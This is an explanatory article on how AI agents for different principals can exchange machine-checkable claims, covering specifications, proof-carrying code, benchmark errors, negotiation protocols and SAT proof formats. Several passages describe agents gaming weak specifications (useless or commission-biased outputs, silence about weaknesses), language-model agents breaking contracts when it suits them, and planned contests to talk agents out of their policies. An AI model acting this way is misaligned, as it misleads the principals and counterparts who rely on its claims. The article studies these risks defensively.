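# Machine-checkable claims between AI agents: specifications, proof formats and what they establish

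## What it means for one AI agent to prove something to another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. It makes bookings and purchases, sends messages, and hands parts of the work to other agents. When two agents serve different principals, each sometimes has to rely on what the other tells it without much reason to trust it. Machine-checkable claims are one way to deal with this. One agent states a claim in a language with exact rules and sends evidence with it. The other runs a program to check the evidence, and if the check succeeds, it can accept the claim without relying on the sender's honesty.

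Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business, and the family cannot inspect it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which whoever does the job may have motives of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect the nature of the problem to change once AI agents act for many different users, with objectives that outsiders do not know.

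Suppose the agency's agent sends the family's agent a small program to search the family's calendar for free dates, with the assurance "this program never writes outside its own memory". The family's agent would run the program on a machine that also holds passwords and bank details. If the assurance is false, the program could alter other programs on that machine.

### The parts of a checkable claim

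The agency's agent is the prover, which makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the family's agent is the verifier, which checks the evidence. The claim is the statement about memory, which is too imprecise in English for a program to check. "Its own memory" might mean only the block of addresses that the operating system allocates at the start, or it might also include memory the program acquires later. A specification removes this ambiguity by expressing the claim in a formal language, where it has one exact meaning. For example, one specification is that on every input, every address the program writes to lies between *a* and *a* + *n*.

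The claim comes with a certificate, which is any evidence that a program can check. The certificate may be a formal proof, which is a derivation written out so fully that a program can check every step by fixed rules. It may also be a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to convince the verifier that the claim is true without revealing anything else, or a statement signed by hardware about the software running on it. The program that accepts or rejects the certificate is called the checker. It must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim, except with negligible probability in the case of cryptographic proofs, where a lucky forgery is possible in principle.

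A valid certificate can still be about the wrong thing. For example, the agency's agent might prove the claim for last month's version of the program but send this month's. Binding ties a certificate to one specific program, model, message or action. In Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, the receiving machine checks that the evidence is acceptable under the agreed rules, that it concerns the policy the receiver requires, and that it matches the code actually sent.

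An accepted certificate establishes its claim only if the trusted base is correct. This base consists of the checker, the hardware, the axioms, and any model of the world on which the proof relies. A recent case from Linux shows how much can depend on it. Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the core of the operating system once a built-in analyser has found them safe. The analyser rejects many safe programs because its reasoning is crude. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, would let the user send a proof in the doubtful cases and would add a checker of about 5,000 lines.

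Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in that checker. One of its rules, about comparing two products, holds for ordinary integers but fails for the fixed-width numbers that processors use. For example, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128 in eight bits. The rule therefore lets through a false equation, from which any statement follows. Cai and colleagues used it to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every condition, true or false. Their replacement checker, Keel, comes with a formal proof of soundness, but its users still have to trust the C compiler, the part of Linux that writes out the condition, and the definitions of machine arithmetic.

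### What signatures, logs, tests and reputations show

Agents and their operators often offer other things, such as digital signatures, where a proof is wanted. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check. A signature on the calendar program would show that the agency's key signed exactly these bytes, but nothing about how the program uses memory. Necula and Lee (1996) remark in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that one can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one. They also concede that signatures are probably quicker to check than proofs, and much quicker to produce.

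A reputable signer doesn't help much either. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula points out that trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously, and that the compilers they write can't be fully trusted either. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature check would not have caught this, since the maintainer was entitled to publish the package.

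A complete, unaltered log would show where the program wrote on its past runs, but a stray write would appear there only after the damage was done. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) raises this objection for agents that act in the world, arguing that a log helps to reconstruct what happened but cannot establish beforehand that an action will be safe.

Tests do come beforehand, and a single stray write during a test refutes the claim. But a passed test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and a program that reads just two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. For example, Sun ran the Linux checker on a large set of benchmark proofs with sanitizers (tools that watch a running program for bad memory accesses) and reported no memory errors. A year later, Cai and colleagues found that one of the checker's rules could write past the end of an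 array.

A reputation summarises how others say the agency's agent has behaved. It is weak evidence for the memory claim even when the reviews are honest, because earlier customers may have run other programs, or run this one on inputs that did no harm. Reviews may also be dishonest. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets clients rate AI agents on public blockchains, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The protocol also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues saw no live deployment of it up to May 2026.

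A formal proof of the memory claim would establish it for every input before the program first runs, regardless of who wrote the program. It would not show whether the program picks sensible dates or copies the calendar to a rival agency, because the specification covers neither. Gabbay makes the general point that a certificate shows the formal condition holds, but not whether it was the right condition to require.

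### Why the prover supplies the proof

The family's agent can't always replace the certificate with its own analysis of the program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

Strictly, writing outside memory is a matter of how a program runs rather than what it computes, but the same kind of argument applies. Take any program P and build a second program that runs P in a sealed-off simulation and, once P finishes, writes to a forbidden address. The second program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A perfect analyser for memory safety would therefore also tell us whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. (All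 this concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. On a real machine the analysis is finite but can be hopelessly long.)

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program may still have a proof. In any sound proof system the two sides agree on, though, some safe programs will have no proof. If every safe program had one, an analyser could search through all possible proofs while also trying the program on every possible input. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the analyser would work for every program, which the theorem rules out. The lack of a proof therefore does not show that a claim is false. As a workaround, Necula and Lee suggest that the program's author add a check just before a doubtful memory access, which makes the program easier to prove safe but a little slower.

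Checking a proof is different work from finding one. Each step of a formal proof applies a rule from a fixed list to earlier steps, and the checker confirms that each rule was applied correctly. In Sun's design, a solver of more than 500,000 lines searches for the proof on the user's side, and only the much smaller checker runs where a mistake would be dangerous. It also makes sense to leave the search to the program's author, who understands the program better than its users do, as *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* observes.

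A machine-checked proof does not need a reliable or human author. Cai and colleagues used AI tools to help write the proofs for Keel, the longest of which is 52,398 lines long. They do not rely on the tools for correctness, because Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, checks every proof.

### Proof-carrying code and the packet filter

Necula and Lee worked out this arrangement for software in 1996, under the name proof-carrying code. In their description, agent A has compiled a program and must convince agent B, which does not trust A, that the result is safe. Their main experiment used packet filters, small routines that an application gives to the operating system to check each packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether the application should receive it. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a stray write could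 corrupt anything on the machine. The standard protection was to interpret the filter in a restricted language and check its memory accesses as they happened. Filters run this way were about ten times slower than Necula and Lee's.

The process starts with the kernel's designer, who publishes a safety policy. For packet filters it had four rules:

- the filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area;
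- it may write only to the scratch area;
- it may jump only forwards in its own code, so that it must finish;
- it must leave certain reserved registers (storage slots in the processor) alone.

In its formal version, the policy states what a filter may assume when the kernel calls it. Register r1 holds the packet's address, r2 its length, which is at least 64 bytes, and r3 the address of the 16-byte scratch area. Write rd(*a*) for "address *a* is safe to read" and wr(*a*) for "address *a* is safe to read and write". The policy then grants

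- rd(r1 + *i*) for every multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ *i* < r2,
- wr(r3 + *j*) for every multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ *j* < 16,

and adds that the packet and the scratch area do not overlap. The multiples of 8 are there because the processor reads and writes eight bytes at a time. The policy also fixes the rules of inference that a proof may use.

The next step is to compute, from the filter's machine code, the exact statement that needs proof. A procedure works backwards from the last instruction to the first. Where the code reads from an address *a*, the procedure adds the requirement rd(*a*), and where the code writes, wr(*a*). At a branch it requires both continuations to be safe, each under the condition that leads to it. Where the code does arithmetic, the procedure substitutes the computed expression for the register that receives the result. The outcome is a single statement:

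for all register values and memory contents, Pre ⇒ VC

Here Pre stands for the policy's assumptions and VC, short for "verification condition", for the requirements gathered from the code.

The simplest of the four filters in the experiment accepts every packet that uses the Internet Protocol (IP), which it recognises by comparing a 16-bit field with a fixed value. On an Ethernet network that field occupies bytes 12 and 13, so a filter can load the eight bytes starting at byte 8 and extract the field. The only memory access is then a read at r1 + 8, and the statement to prove reduces to Pre ⇒ rd(r1 + 8). The offset 8 is a multiple of 8, is not negative, and is smaller than r2, which is at least 64, so the policy's first grant permits the read. If the filter tried to write to the packet at that address instead, the statement would require wr(r1 + 8), which the policy never grants, so no proof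 would exist.

The filter's author then finds the proof and attaches it to the machine code. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they call a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it ran without intervention, but occasionally a programmer had to add an arithmetic fact.

When the kernel receives the package, it extracts the machine code and recomputes the statement to be proved, without relying on anything the author says about the code. It then checks that the enclosed proof proves that statement. These steps bind the proof to the code without cryptography. If someone alters the code on the way, the statement will very likely change and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the altered package still passes, the new code also obeys the policy. After the check, the filter runs at full speed, with no further checks on its memory accesses.

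Necula and Lee reported these figures for a 175 MHz processor. The size covers the machine code, the proof and a table for decoding the proof.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP (address-lookup) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
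| Packets to one port under TCP, a protocol that runs over IP | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proof was about three times as large as the code. After 1,200 packets, the TCP filter had saved as much time over the interpreted version as the checking had taken. The network at Carnegie Mellon University, where the two worked, carried about 1,000 packets a second at the time. The checker was about five pages of C.

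Packet filters are an easy case because the policy forbids loops. A proof about a program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every iteration, and finding invariants is hard to automate. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that contains a loop. The package was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They also warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size, though none of their examples did.

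In the recent Linux work, Sun's benchmark proofs range from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest take just under three seconds to check. Most certificates in practice are small, and Keel checks 98.6% of all certificates inside the kernel in about 12 to 13 microseconds each.

### Five kinds of claim

Proof-carrying code deals with claims about programs. Agents also make claims about outputs, actions, past computations and their own future conduct, and some of these are much harder to prove than others.

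A claim about an output, such as "this timetable has no clashes", is often the easiest to verify, because the verifier can sometimes check the output directly, without a certificate. Tomašev and colleagues note that direct checking fails for open-ended research and for matters of taste, such as logo design.

A claim about an action, such as "this booking keeps the total under 2,000 euros", may need only a short proof, but the proof is only as reliable as the description of what the action does, including whether the price covers fees.

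Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding claims about how programs behave, such as the one about memory. In practice, how hard such a claim is to prove depends on the program's size, its loops and how much the specification requires.

To prove a claim about a computation, such as "I ran this program on your data and got this result", an agent has to convince another agent that didn't see the program run, but it has no theorem to discover. This requires special hardware or cryptography. One cryptographic option is a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of what it ran. Producing the proof usually takes far more computation than running the program.

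A claim about the agent's own future conduct, such as "I will send your passport only to the consulate", is the hardest to prove, because it covers situations that have not yet arisen and nobody has an exact description of how a language model will behave in them. Ciliberto and colleagues confine the agent and require a proof for each action before it runs, so they don't have to predict what the model will do.

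## Writing the claim: specifications that both sides accept

A specification that two agents rely on must have one exact meaning and refer only to things that both of them can observe or have fixed in advance. Both agents can check "this booking costs less than 2,000 euros" against the price in their copies of the offer. If the hotel charges in Swiss francs, they also have to fix an exchange rate, such as the one the European Central Bank publishes on the day of booking. "The agency considers this a fair price" fails however carefully it is worded, because the family's agent can't observe what the agency considers fair.

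### From beliefs to commitments

Designers of agent languages ran into this problem in the 1990s. They wanted agents from different organisations to understand each other's messages, and a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), wrote formal definitions for the common types of message. The definitions concern the sender's state of mind. Under the standard as published by FIPA (2002), agent *i* may inform agent *j* that φ only if

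Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Here Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. The rest means that *i* does not think *j* already has an opinion about φ, whether firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ, but whether to believe φ too depends on how much it trusts the sender. The standard assumes that senders are sincere, which agents that serve different principals can hardly assume of each other. A footnote excludes cases where an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information.

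Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to such a language. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argued that checking conformance should be ordinary program verification, because the condition on the sender is a specification. But nobody could verify that a program had beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind, he wrote, because nobody knew how to attribute them to an arbitrary program.

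Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that is defined for every program. A program's local state is its current position in its code and the contents of its memory. The program knows φ if φ holds whenever it is in that local state. For example, if a booking program can reach line 40 only after the hotel has confirmed, at line 40 it knows that the hotel has confirmed. Anyone who has the code of all the programs involved can therefore check "inform", but a family whose agent has only the agency's messages can't.

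In Chopra and Singh's chapter in *Multiagent Systems*, a merchant tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, and it doesn't. The merchant may have sincerely believed it, lied, or been unsure and wanted to close the deal. The customer couldn't find out which without auditing the merchant's databases, and learning that the merchant had been sincere would be little consolation.

Another approach specifies only the order of messages, not their meaning. This makes compliance easy to check, but the rules can prohibit harmless actions. Chopra and Singh note that if the protocol puts shipping before payment, a customer who pays early has violated it, although nobody is worse off.

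Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In the notation of the chapter, C(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*) means that *x* is committed to *y* to bring about *u* if *r* holds. A bookseller's offer to sell Alice *Brave New World* for $12 becomes

C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW)

Once Alice pays, EBook owes her the book unconditionally. Sending the book ends the commitment. Alice can also release EBook from it, and EBook can delegate it to another seller. None of this requires either side to know what the other believes.

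The example still leaves out two things a checker would need. In the notation, Alice just declares that she has paid, but strangers would want a payment record that both accept. There is also no deadline, so EBook is never in breach, because it could always send the book later. Even so, the approach remains relevant. In *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, Chopra contrasts such formal protocols with today's language-model agents, which coordinate in ambiguous natural language.

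### Kinds of specification

The missing deadline matters because only some specifications can be enforced by watching a program as it runs. The table uses two symbols from temporal logic, the logic of statements about time: □φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment, and ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment.

| Kind | Example | Meaning | Enforceable by watching one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
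| Input-output relation | ∀x: cost(f(x)) ≤ budget(x) | Every itinerary keeps to the customer's budget | Yes, by withholding a bad output |
| Invariant | □(spent ≤ 2000) | Spending never exceeds 2,000 euros | Yes |
| Temporal property (safety) | □(read(F) → □¬send) | After reading file F, the program sends nothing | Yes |
| Temporal property (liveness) | □(request → ◇reply) | Every request eventually gets a reply | No |
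| Information flow | ∀r, r′: public(r) = public(r′) → sent(r) = sent(r′) | Runs that differ only in secret data send the same messages | No |
| Statistical bound | Pr[error] ≤ 0.01 | On inputs from an agreed source, at most 1% of answers are wrong | No |

The last column follows from a theorem that the computer scientist Fred Schneider published in 2000 about monitors, programs that follow another program's actions and stop it before a forbidden one. As Basin (2012) summarises it, a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in the run, so the monitor can stop the program just before it. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list requirements outside this class, such as servicing every request and having an average execution time of three seconds.

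A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no unfinished run can violate it. A request that has waited a week may still get a reply. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, and a monitor can then establish that the deadline was missed. The monitor can't prevent the breach, because it can stop a program but can't make it reply in time. A contract with deadlines therefore also needs a penalty, or money held in advance.

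Information flow is harder, because a violation may not show up in any single run. Suppose the calendar program searches airline A first if the family has a hospital appointment that week, and airline B first if it doesn't. Each run looks like an ordinary flight search, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from the order whether there is an appointment. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the appointment. Basin's *Enforceable Security Policies* calls requirements like this, which concern sets of runs, hyper-properties. A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter safety property instead. Forbidding all messages after the program reads the calendar would stop this leak, but it would also stop the flight search.

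A single answer can't refute a statistical bound and does little to support one, but many runs together can provide evidence. If the true error rate were 1% or more, 299 independent trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, because 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. The two sides have to agree on where the test inputs come from, or the prover can choose easy ones.

A formal proof can establish more than a monitor can, because it is derived from the code and covers every possible run. It can show that a program always replies, or that its messages never depend on the appointment, provided someone can find the proof. Such proofs are mostly unavailable for language models.

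### Sorting, honesty and the right hotel

Choosing the right kind of specification doesn't make its content right. Suppose the family's agent asks for a list of hotel prices in ascending order, and writes the requirement on the output *ys* as

for all positions i < j: ys[i] ≤ ys[j]

The agency's agent returns an empty list with a valid proof that it is sorted. An empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. A list of a thousand zeros would also pass.

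The obvious repair is to require the same elements as in the input *xs*. If "same elements" means only that every value in one list also occurs in the other, then the input 120, 80, 120 allows the output 80, 120, and one hotel has vanished. The specification has to count:

for every value v: count(v, ys) = count(v, xs)

With both conditions, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, so the prover cannot meet the specification with an unwanted one. Specifications outside arithmetic rarely narrow the output this far. If the list contains whole hotel records, hotels with equal prices can appear in either order, and the agency can put the ones that pay it commission first. It can also leave hotels out before the sorting starts, because the specification only relates the output to the input, which the agency chose.

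"The agent is honest" has no formula of this kind. Defining honesty as saying only what one believes leads back to FIPA's problem. Defining it as saying only what is true would require a formal account of everything the agent might talk about. The two sides can agree on narrower conditions:

- every price the agent quotes matches the hotel's signed price list at that moment;
- the agent reports any commission it receives on a booking;
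- it quotes all customers the same price on the same day.

The family's agent can check the price condition without help, but it would need the agency's accounts to check the commission condition and other customers' quotes to check the equal-price condition. An agent could satisfy all of these conditions and still mislead, for example by describing a building site next door as "an area undergoing regeneration". Rules can ban specific phrases like this one but can't cover every misleading phrase.

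"The hotel suits a family" can be partly written in a formal language. The agents could specify that the hotel has a room with at least four beds, offers a cot, and is within 500 metres of a beach on an agreed map. A program can check each condition against a record, but the hotel may have filled in the record wrongly, and a proof can be valid even if the records it uses are false. Records can't show whether the hotel is quiet enough or whether these particular children would like it. The agents could agree to accept a language model's judgment on those questions. They could then check that the model answered yes, but the hotel might still not suit the family.

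### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can misstate what was meant even in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions and nobody has a commission at stake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looks for such errors in collections of problems for AI systems that write proofs in Lean. Each collection pairs problems in English with Lean statements. An AI system has to prove the Lean statement, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. The kernel has no access to the English version, so it can't detect a mistranslation.

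The audit covered 10,318 problems across 13 released versions of five widely used collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. These programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which had a machine-checked demonstration of an error, such as a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction in its assumptions.

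The larger number is a count of findings, which are often only warnings, and it includes many problems more than once because several of the 13 versions are copies or corrected editions of one another. On one collection, a language model reviewed the warnings and cut them from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed error. But the programs could not detect most mismatches of meaning, so the true number of faulty statements could be lower or higher.

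Two examples show how a Lean statement can differ from the original problem. One competition problem is to prove that if you take 997 points in the plane and colour the midpoint of every pair red, there are at least 1,991 red points. At first, the Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. This made the statement false, because if all the points coincide, there is only one red point. Another problem is to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contains only the inequality.

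Some faults come from Lean's own conventions, and a reader who knows the mathematics but not the conventions would miss them. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem is to prove that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, where 2, for example, is both 1² + 1 and 1² − 4·1 + 5. But Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0, so it gets 5 for *b* = 1. It also gets 5 for *b* = 2, 3 and 4, and larger numbers after that. No value of *b* gives 2, so the statement is false in Lean.

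Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. An early version of one problem about repeating words assumed that a word has period *N* and no smaller period. In Lean, "no smaller period" also ruled out period zero, but every word has period zero, since shifting it by nothing leaves it unchanged. So the assumptions could never all hold, and a solver could prove the theorem in a few steps without using any fact about words.

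Provers do find places where a formal statement is weaker than the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system produced a trivial proof.

Errors in problem statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 faulty problems as originally stated. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a different collection, repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the success rates of the provers tested. I expect these two kinds of error to lead to different outcomes between agents.

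A prover has every reason to object when a specification is impossible to satisfy, but it can satisfy a weak one with little effort and not report the weakness. The verifier's side therefore has to look for weaknesses itself.

AI systems can help somewhat with that search. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, caught 91% of the errors in 92 problems chosen because their errors were mostly known. But only 24% of the errors it flagged were real, so a person still had to go through them.

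### How two agents arrive at one specification

In those collections one party wrote the statement and everyone else took it as given. Two agents with different principals have to settle on it together. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) divides the work into four steps:

1. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy.
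2. The agents negotiate their separate policies into a joint one.
3. A "security reasoner" turns the joint policy into a protocol that the agents can run.
4. Each agent reports to its user, with a short and convincing statement of what happened.

The family's wishes might be "somewhere nice, not too expensive, and don't tell everyone we're away". The policy might be that the total stays under 2,000 euros and that only the hotel they book learns their dates. The agency may want to keep its lowest acceptable price secret. A joint policy could be that each side learns whether both would accept some price, and nothing more about the other's limit.

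To write the protocol for such a policy, ARIA suggests that a designer first describe what a perfectly trustworthy third party would do, which here is to take both limits and announce "yes" or "no". A second component would then look for a cryptographic protocol that achieves the same result without the third party, and prove it secure. The description of the imaginary third party serves as the specification and is much shorter than the cryptography.

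Most of this is still a research agenda. ARIA asks whether an agent can help users discover what they want, fill gaps and resolve contradictions without asking too many questions, and whether two agents can safely negotiate in natural language at all. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme that seeks, among other things, contract languages and safeguards against agents being talked out of their policies. ARIA also plans an Arena, a public competition that scores agents on completing their tasks and respecting their policies. Some contestants will aim only to make other agents break their policies.

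*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) is an early example of a language in which agents could write a joint protocol. It builds on choreographies, which are programs that describe a whole exchange from a neutral point of view. In the paper's example, a buyer sends a book title and the seller replies with a price. The buyer then accepts or declines, and on acceptance they exchange book and money. A compiler derives each party's program from the choreography and guarantees that each party sends only messages the other is waiting for, so they never get stuck.

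A choreography does not include either party's reasons for taking part. Pact therefore adds three constructs. One marks the points where a party makes a choice, such as the seller's choice of price. Another records what a party cares about, such as the quality of the book. The third marks facts about the world that neither party chooses, such as what that quality is. The protocol then describes a game in the mathematical sense, and each agent can calculate whether playing is worthwhile. The shared text includes the fact that the buyer values quality but not how much, because a sensible buyer would not reveal that honestly. Each agent fills in its own estimates privately.

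As a test, Gopinathan and colleagues computed strategies for the book sale. The simplest buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality and is more likely to accept at higher prices. A seller who anticipates this charges a high price for any book. A buyer who reasons about such a seller gives the price much less weight. This reproduces part of the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't judge quality stop trusting its signals. The result shows that one can analyse a Pact protocol before signing up to it, but it covers only one small sale. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet given the language a formal semantics or proved that the translation into games is correct, so a Pact protocol does not quite have the single exact meaning that a specification needs.

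Samuele Marro, with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa, studied whether language-model agents can negotiate contracts themselves. In the ARIA interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that agents with no trust in each other can come up with useful contracts and write them as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out the terms automatically. Marro describes the resulting enforcement as impossible to undermine, but gives no success rates. However, while a smart contract can hold a deposit and release it on a certain date, it can't observe whether the hotel was quiet, and it enforces a badly drafted term as strictly as a good one.

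How well agents draft therefore matters, and the evidence is not encouraging. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. The agents left out contingencies, such as what happens if a delivery is late, even though these are easy to express in natural language. They also broke contracts when it suited them. Telling them not to, or letting them expect to deal with each other again, reduced the breaches but often made the contracts much less profitable. Formal terms would make some of these breaches detectable, but wouldn't supply the missing contingencies. To study this trade-off, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test in which self-interested agents bargain using contracts that range from ordinary language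 to code.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

One objection is that formal checking only moves the difficulty. Before, the family had to trust the agency's program, and now it has to trust a specification, which may be just as hard to get right. The Lean audit supports this objection, since experts had published the faulty statements it found, most of which are only a few lines long.

The usual reply is that a specification is short and public, so many people can review it and many agents can reuse it. In the packet filter example, four rules covered every filter that anyone might write, and a mistake in the rules needed correcting only once. The audit also supports this reply, since it was possible only because the statements were public. Several of the faults described above no longer exist in current versions. Besides reading the specification, reviewers can search by machine for counterexamples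 and contradictory assumptions, or try to satisfy it with something useless, like the empty list.

The reply is convincing for requirements that many agents share, such as memory safety or a spending limit. It is much weaker for a contract that two agents have just drafted for a single holiday and that nobody else has reviewed. The agents would do better to assemble the contract from standard clauses and fill in only the dates and amounts, although it would then leave out anything the clauses don't cover.

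Reuse also requires both sides to refer to the same text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least five widely used versions of miniF2F, one of the Lean collections, and research papers often don't state which one they used. Definitions also change. The first Lean version of a textbook problem about "perfect sets" spelled out the term's definition because Lean's mathematical library didn't have one yet, and a later version uses the library's definition. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but a proof of one statement is not a proof of the other until someone has also proved that the definitions agree. Two agents that refer to a specification only by name can therefore check the same certificate against different statements and reach different verdicts.

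## Proof formats and the programs that check them

Two agents that agree on a specification must still agree on a format for the evidence. Suppose the agency's agent tells the family's agent, "no package on our list meets all your conditions". If such a package existed, the agency could show it. A negative answer needs a proof because, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out, it gives the receiver nothing to inspect.

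If strangers are to exchange proofs, their format should meet six requirements:

- The file means the same thing to both sides. Even numbers can go wrong: drat-trim, a widely used checker, takes the leading zero in −010 as a sign of base eight and reads −8, while Philipp's checkers read −10.
- The checker is small enough for people to examine, or for someone to prove correct.
- The verifier can predict how long a check will take. Otherwise a sender could tie it up with one slow proof.
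- Checking doesn't involve running the sender's code.
- The format stays readable when the software around it changes.
- At least two independent checkers exist, so that a mistake in one of them shows up as a disagreement.

LRAT, a format for problems with yes-or-no variables, comes closest to meeting all six, but it can express the least.

### Refutation traces from SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula in yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold.

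Say the family will stay at hotel A or hotel B and arrive on Friday or Saturday. Let *x* mean "hotel A" and *y* mean "Friday", so that ¬*x* means hotel B and ¬*y* means Saturday. Every combination turns out to be full:

| Number | Clause | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y | Hotel B from Saturday |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y | Hotel B from Friday |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y | Hotel A from Saturday |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y | Hotel A from Friday |

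Philipp uses these four clauses to illustrate LRAT. As a file, the refutation has two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line starts with the number of a new clause, followed by the clause itself and a zero that marks its end. In the clause, 1 stands for *x*, 2 for *y* and a minus sign for "not". The rest of the line lists the hints, which are the numbers of earlier clauses, and ends with another zero.

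Line 5 adds the clause *x*, with hints 1 and 2. To check it, the checker assumes ¬*x*. The only alternative left in clause 1 is then *y*, so *y* must hold. But clause 2 requires *x* or ¬*y*, and both are now false. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so *x* follows.

Line 6 adds the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no alternatives. Clause 5 requires *x* to be true, and clause 3 then requires *y* to be true, which makes every alternative in clause 4 false. So no combination of truth values satisfies all four clauses.

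The older format DRAT leaves out the hints, so the same proof shrinks to `1 0` and `0`, and the checker has to work out which clauses to use. That is easy with four clauses, but *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) notes that a single line of a real proof can force thousands of values, one after another, and that finding them is the slowest part of the check. With hints, the checker only looks up the clauses it is given. Its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the hints, so the file size gives a fair idea of how long the check will take. Nobody has to trust the hints, because a wrong one can only make a correct proof fail.

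Both formats also have lines that delete clauses to save memory. Both allow RAT steps, which add clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, a solver might add clauses that define a new variable *z* as an abbreviation for "hotel A from Friday". These clauses don't follow from the formula, because it never mentions *z*. To justify a RAT step, the solver picks one literal (a variable or its negation) in the new clause. For every existing clause that contains the opposite literal, the checker removes that opposite literal, combines the remaining literals with the new clause, and checks that the result follows. LRAT supplies hints for each of these checks.

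In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues thought writing LRAT directly would slow solvers too much. They had the solver write DRAT, used drat-trim to add the hints, and passed the result to checkers they had proved correct, one in Coq (now Rocq) and one in ACL2, another proof assistant. The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT itself. *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty hexagon, used this feature to send the proof straight from the solver to a verified checker without storing the huge file. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof from CaDiCaL now takes less time than finding it.

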